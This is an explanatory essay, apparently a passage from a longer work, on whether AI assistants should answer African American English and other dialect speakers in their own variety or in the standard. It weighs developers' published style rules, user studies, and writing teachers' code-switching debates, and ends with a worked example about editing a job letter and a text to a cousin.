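Whether people want replies in dialect seems to depend less on stigma than on how they normally use the standard language. Swiss German has high prestige, yet Swiss speakers cared more about a chatbot understanding their dialect than answering in it. A reply in the standard is unremarkable to people who already read it in everyday messages, but it can sound like a letter from the government to those who use it only for official business.

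The default variety should therefore differ by language. SAE is a reasonable default for written replies to AAE speakers, as is Standard German for most dialect speakers in the survey. An Arabic assistant has more reason to answer casual questions in the user's dialect, while still drafting formal letters in MSA. Assistants should match the user's script and spelling, particularly in Hinglish. Voice assistants may need a different default from chatbots, since many German speakers wanted voice assistants to use dialect but fewer wanted this from chatbots.

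Developers should base these choices on what a person writes rather than on their location. Bawa and colleagues recruited only people from India, yet about one in six knew only basic Hindi. Amazon lets users in India decide for themselves by telling Alexa to speak English and Hindi.

Whether an assistant should use a dialect before the user does also depends on the dialect. The nudge bot used Hindi before its user did, and one participant was delighted to discover that it could. But an assistant that used a habitual "be" with someone who had written only in SAE would be guessing at that person's race. For AAE, a developer could keep the part of the rule that tells the assistant to back off and drop the part that tells it to use the dialect first.

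## Developers' rules and the argument over a default

Some AI companies publish rules that guide decisions such as whether an assistant should ever reply in African American English (AAE) without being asked. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has detailed rules on tone, grammar, accents and condescension, but its rules on written style don't mention dialect. A developer has to work out how they apply to a tenant who writes, "My heat be going out and my baby sick."

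### What OpenAI's style rules imply for dialect

OpenAI gives its own fixed rules the most authority, then instructions from companies that build products on its models, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't also have to say that swearing is allowed. Most of the style rules are guidelines, so a message written in AAE could in principle override them.

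Under one guideline, replies should use "correct spelling, grammar, and punctuation." The guideline doesn't specify a variety of English, and "Tell the landlord the heat be going out" is correct in AAE but incorrect in Standard American English (SAE). A model trained mostly on standard English will probably apply the rules of SAE.

Under another guideline, the model should sound like a colleague by default and be polite enough that the user could show the reply to a coworker, teacher or doctor, but the user's tone can change this. If someone opens with "yooooooooo", OpenAI wants the model to answer "Yo! What's up?" and counts "Hello! How can I assist you today?" as a violation. In another example, a user who types "girlllllll GUESS WHAT" before announcing an acceptance to law school gets "Yessss congrats!"

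A model could easily mistake AAE, which is a dialect, for a casual tone. The tenant with a sick baby and a broken heater is asking a serious question, but if the model takes the missing "is" as a sign of a casual mood, it may answer with "Yo!" The guideline would be safer for AAE speakers if it instructed models to judge tone from the subject, greeting and punctuation, not grammar.

OpenAI is stricter about spoken conversations. The assistant should be willing to speak in any accent without exaggerating it, but it should not change the way it speaks, even to match the user, unless the user asks. If a user asks about Mount Everest, switching to a Nepalese accent is a violation. If the user then requests that accent, the assistant should change only its pronunciation and rhythm, and adding phrases like "my friend" and "brave sherpas" is also a violation. Under these rules, someone who asks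 only for a Black-sounding voice should get one with SAE wording, the combination that did best with Finch's students, and would have to ask for AAE grammar too.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the model answers a Korean question in Korean without being asked to, whereas it adopts an accent on request. Written dialect falls somewhere between the two. The commercial chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested seem to treat Nigerian Pidgin more like a language and AAE more like an accent.

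In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wearing traditional clothes on video asks for dinner recipes. OpenAI considers it presumptuous to suggest dishes from the culture the clothes seem to indicate. In a further example, a user says that Massachusetts is their favorite state. OpenAI considers it condescending to point out that Massachusetts is officially a commonwealth, and also objects to a reply that quietly replaces "state" with "commonwealth". By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't tell the tenant that the correct phrase is "is going out", or slip a corrected version of the tenant's sentence into its answer. It can usually avoid both by starting with the advice.

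These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that the models don't fully follow them yet. The rules also keep changing. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles for users aged 13 to 17 less than two months after this version.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more general. It lets Claude adapt its tone and style to the setting and cautions against unfounded assumptions about a user's age. Guessing a user's race from a missing "is" would also rest on weak evidence.

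### The case for replying in dialect

People who write in SAE get replies in their own variety without having to ask, but people who write in AAE usually don't. Smith and colleagues argue that AAE speakers who want replies in AAE and can't get them receive a worse service.

Supporters of mirroring also argue that where a dialect appears affects how people judge it. If people see AAE in songs, jokes and private messages but never in a useful answer about housing law, they can easily go on believing that it is unsuitable for serious subjects. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could weaken that belief by writing AAE well. This argument is part of a wider movement for linguistic justice, which holds that institutions should stop treating stigmatized varieties as defective and stop requiring their speakers to switch to the standard variety.

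Smith and colleagues suggest that people who get worse answers in AAE may learn to type in SAE instead, which they call "digital code switching". The pressure to switch can take a psychological toll in person, and they think it may do so online too, but say this needs more research.

Better understanding of dialects would remove most of that pressure, whichever variety the assistant replied in. If the tenant got equally good advice when asking in either dialect, they would have no practical reason to retype the question. Ease of reading is also a weaker argument for AAE than for Arabic.

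The argument from visibility is harder to answer, but it only works if assistants write AAE well. Models trained to mirror users' dialects have used too little dialect, used too much, or kept using it after the user asked for SAE. A parody of AAE that reached millions of people would do more harm than not using AAE at all. An assistant could also make AAE visible without answering every AAE speaker in it, by writing it on request, explaining its grammar accurately, and translating it without treating it as broken English.

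Smith and colleagues also warn that outsiders could use a model's fluent AAE to pose as members of the community. Russian disinformation accounts have already posed as Black people online. But someone running such an account can tell a model to write in AAE, so the danger comes from the model's ability to write it and would be much the same under any default.

### The case for replying in the standard

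Users often share an assistant's reply with someone else. The tenant might forward the advice to the landlord, read it aloud at a housing office or copy a sentence into a complaint. A reply in SAE suits all of these uses, and OpenAI's test of whether the user could show it to a coworker or doctor reflects a similar concern. Many users also expect an assistant to sound like a professional they have consulted, and most professionals write to strangers in SAE.

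Another advantage of SAE is that the assistant can use it with everyone, so it doesn't have to decide who speaks AAE and can't get that decision wrong. Someone who suddenly gets a reply in AAE may reasonably feel that the assistant has decided what kind of person they are. A supporter of mirroring could fairly object that the assistant would be responding to the tenant's grammar and not guessing at their race, but the tenant can't see what the software is doing.

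However, a model that writes SAE to everyone can still be prejudiced against AAE speakers, who would have less reason to suspect it. SAE can also be unclear. "Remit written notification to the lessor" is SAE, but "Write to your landlord" is better advice for nearly everyone. A developer who chooses SAE for clarity should aim for plain SAE, like the second sentence.

Smith and colleagues question whether any default can be neutral. SAE seems neutral mainly to people who grew up with something close to it. To others it may sound like school, a government office or white America. One user in the next group of studies said that Grammarly, a tool that suggests corrections, makes a person sound "like a Caucasian person". Users may still prefer SAE, but they would be choosing it with those associations in mind.

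### Who examines the default

Smith and colleagues argue that no single behavior is correct for every user, and they don't recommend replacing SAE with automatic mirroring. They think the more important question is who gets to decide. A few companies now make that decision, and speakers of most dialects have little say in it.

A default can also affect people's beliefs about language. People tend to trust automated systems too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Smith and colleagues fear that if users think an assistant is intelligent and it always writes in SAE, they will become more convinced that SAE is the correct way to write. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since it comes from research on automation and on schools. No one has yet compared the beliefs of people who use SAE-only assistants with those of people who use other kinds. People also get this idea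 from books, schools and newspapers, so the assistant's effect may be small.

They recommend that developers test for dialect harms alongside racial and gender bias and publish the results. They also recommend giving communities some control over the data and models that use their language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori-owned nonprofit in New Zealand, ran a competition in 2018 in which speakers recorded more than 300 hours of annotated Māori speech. It used the recordings to build speech recognition and pronunciation tools and set its own rules for protecting the data.

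Working with a large company gives a community less control. A team of 40 volunteers in Iceland helped train OpenAI's GPT-4 in Icelandic grammar and culture, as part of a government effort to keep the language in use. Smith and colleagues point out that OpenAI benefits from this work and that it is unclear how much Icelandic speakers will share in the financial benefit.

AAE speakers would find either arrangement harder to copy. Iceland has a government that can negotiate for its language, and Te Hiku Media can draw on Māori institutions. AAE has tens of millions of potential speakers who disagree with one another, and no body represents them all. A panel of AAE speakers could catch offensive replies and suggest better ones, but it could not settle what every AAE speaker wants. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "help shape".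 A first step would be to ask dialect speakers about the rules before training a model on those rules.

### Letting the user decide

If AAE speakers want different things, the obvious answer is to let each of them choose. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of giving users as much control as is safe. A switch avoids the guesswork that makes automatic mirroring risky, and in the survey of Black Americans it was more popular than automatic detection in nearly every setting.

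The usual objection to offering a choice is that few people change their settings, so the developer's default still applies to almost everyone and needs to be a good one. The people who do find the setting are also likely to be the most confident with software, and may not be the ones who need it most.

A user can also choose without a settings page, by typing "talk to me how I talk" or "keep it in Standard English", and the assistant can follow that until the user changes it. Under OpenAI's rules, a user's later instruction replaces an earlier one. But a company that builds a product on the model outranks the user, so a bank could require its chatbot to use SAE whatever its customers prefer.

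Users' choices also have to take effect. One woman told researchers that her phone kept correcting her words after she had tried to stop it. "I thought I was training you," she said of the phone. She also suggested separate modes for writers and for academic work, then changed her mind because calling the standard mode "academic" would imply that other ways of writing are not academic. Offering a choice between "professional" and "AAE" would likewise imply that AAE is not professional. "Standard American English" and "African American English" would be better labels, although many people who speak AAE don't call it that.

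### When the words belong to the user

An assistant that writes AAE in its own voice may seem to be pretending to belong to a group. The arguments change when someone asks for help with an email, an essay or a text message, because the words will go out under that person's name. If the assistant removes AAE, it changes how that person sounds to other people.

In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 Black Americans about spellcheckers, autocorrect, Grammarly and ChatGPT, and watched them write. Each participant spent three minutes in Google Docs writing a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend, then discussed the corrections Google suggested. A researcher then asked ChatGPT to add ten sentences in the same tone and vernacular.

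Participants disliked the corrections for practical and emotional reasons. One expected a tool to change "fleek", a slang word for "perfect", to "flake", and concluded that such software "wasn't built for us". Others had seen their own names underlined in red. One said the underlining made her self-conscious about words she knew were right, and she particularly resented corrections in private messages. Another participant said, "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong".

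Most of the participants' examples were names or slang rather than AAE grammar. With a longer word list, a spellchecker could stop flagging names and slang, but it would still mark "my baby sick" as an error. The complaint is similar in each case, though, because the software treats something it doesn't recognize as the writer's mistake.

Participants disagreed about ChatGPT's continuations. One gave it an "A for effort". Another compared its language to that of Black characters in 1970s movies and found it "almost disrespectful" for the model to continue in her voice. She still thought that AI tools might sometimes need to communicate in AAE, provided they avoided stereotypes. A few participants wanted the tools to be able to do so.

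Several participants also valued the tools for making their writing more standard. One thought a text generator could help people get a "foot through the door" by getting an email or a job application past an automated screening system. She also said autocorrect had helped her parents, who are not native English speakers, write to vendors. A correction that is useful in an application can therefore be intrusive in a text to a friend.

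The interviews had only 13 participants, so they can't show how common these views are. Basoah and colleagues recruited partly through the lead researcher's social media and group chats. Twelve participants were under 35, and ten had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers also invited participants to use slang in the writing task, which may have drawn their attention to problems with slang.

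Autocomplete can change a person's writing even when they haven't asked for a correction. In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha published an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles and saved the Americans more effort. The experiment was more about culture and style than dialect, but suggestions could change grammar in the same way. If a phone keeps offering "is" after "my baby", accepting it is easier than ignoring it. A tool that learned from the user's earlier messages to the same person would put less pressure on them to change how they write.

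### What teachers disagree about

Writing teachers have argued about similar choices for more than fifty years. In 1974 the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an American association of writing teachers, adopted a resolution called "Students' Right to Their Own Language". It affirmed students' right to "their own patterns and varieties of language" and rejected the idea that only one American dialect is acceptable. Teachers still had to work out what to do when a student handed in an essay in AAE.

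One answer is code-switching, which in this debate means choosing one variety for home and another for school or work. Rebecca Wheeler and Rachel Swords developed lessons in which students compare the two grammars and learn when to use each. The teacher doesn't call the home variety wrong. The course at Aurora University used the same kind of comparison.

Supporters argue that students need Standard American English (SAE) whether or not the world is fair. In the 1980s, the educator Lisa Delpit made the related argument that teachers put Black students at a disadvantage when they leave the rules of powerful institutions unstated. Children whose families already know the rules learn them at home.

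Critics reply that a student who may use AAE only at home still learns that it is second-rate. Vershawn Ashanti Young instead defends code-meshing, the combining of varieties in the same piece of writing, including formal writing. Young does this throughout the 2010 essay "Should Writers Use They Own English?", a response to the literary scholar Stanley Fish, who wanted colleges to teach standard English. Young argues that prejudice comes from readers' attitudes, not from anyone's dialect.

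Young is right about where the prejudice comes from, but a job applicant can't change an employer's attitude before the deadline. Code-switching protects that applicant now. Code-meshing might make employers more accepting if enough people did it, but the people taking that risk would be those who already face discrimination. Smith and colleagues describe harm from code-switching too, because Black students who feel compelled to adopt SAE can suffer in their schoolwork and self-image.

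An assistant has less reason than a teacher to take a side. A teacher has months to discuss these questions with a student and some responsibility for what the student learns. A person who asks an assistant to fix a letter usually just wants the letter fixed. If the person wants to learn, the assistant can explain the differences by comparing the two dialects as systems. If a writer mixes AAE into an essay on purpose, the assistant should be able to edit the essay and keep the AAE.

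### "Fix my grammar"

Suppose someone sends an assistant this request: "Fix my grammar, they hiring Monday. I been at the front desk three years. When the manager out, I be handling the complaints." The next day the same person writes: "Fix my grammar, my cousin waiting on this. Mama be asking about you. You coming Sunady?"

The same three words mean different things in the two cases. An employer will read the first message, so the user almost certainly wants SAE. The cousin presumably knows how the user talks, and the only clear mistake in the second message is "Sunady". The table shows what supporters of each position would probably recommend.

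| Position | Job letter | Text to the cousin | Assistant's own comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror the user | Write it in SAE for the employer | Fix "Sunady" | In AAE |
| Reply in the standard | Write it in SAE | Fix "Sunady" | In SAE |
| Question the standard | Write it in SAE if the user wants that, without calling the AAE wrong | Fix "Sunady" | In a variety that AAE speakers helped to choose |
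| Let the user choose | Write it in SAE and make the changes easy to undo | Fix "Sunady" and offer SAE only if asked | In whichever variety the user has requested |
| Teach code-switching | Write it in SAE and explain the changes if the user wants to learn | Fix "Sunady" | No particular view |
| Teach code-meshing | Let the user keep some AAE after explaining the risk | Fix "Sunady" | No particular view |

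The positions agree about the cousin and mostly agree about the letter. They differ mainly over the assistant's own comments, which might be just one line, such as "Here's the letter." So a developer could get most of the editing right without settling the argument over mirroring.

An assistant that put everything into SAE would write "Mom is asking about you. Are you coming on Sunday?" The cousin might wonder why the message sounds so stiff, and the rewrite loses the habitual meaning of "be asking". If the user had pasted the text without saying who it was for, the assistant could fix the typo and ask whether to put the rest into SAE or, since the message is so short, give both versions and let the user pick.

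The risk is greater in the job letter, where a careless edit would turn "I be handling the complaints" into "I am handling the complaints", which sounds like a temporary task. A good edit would be "I have worked at the front desk for three years, and I handle complaints whenever the manager is out." Both are correct SAE, but the employer would learn only from the second that the applicant regularly does part of the manager's job.
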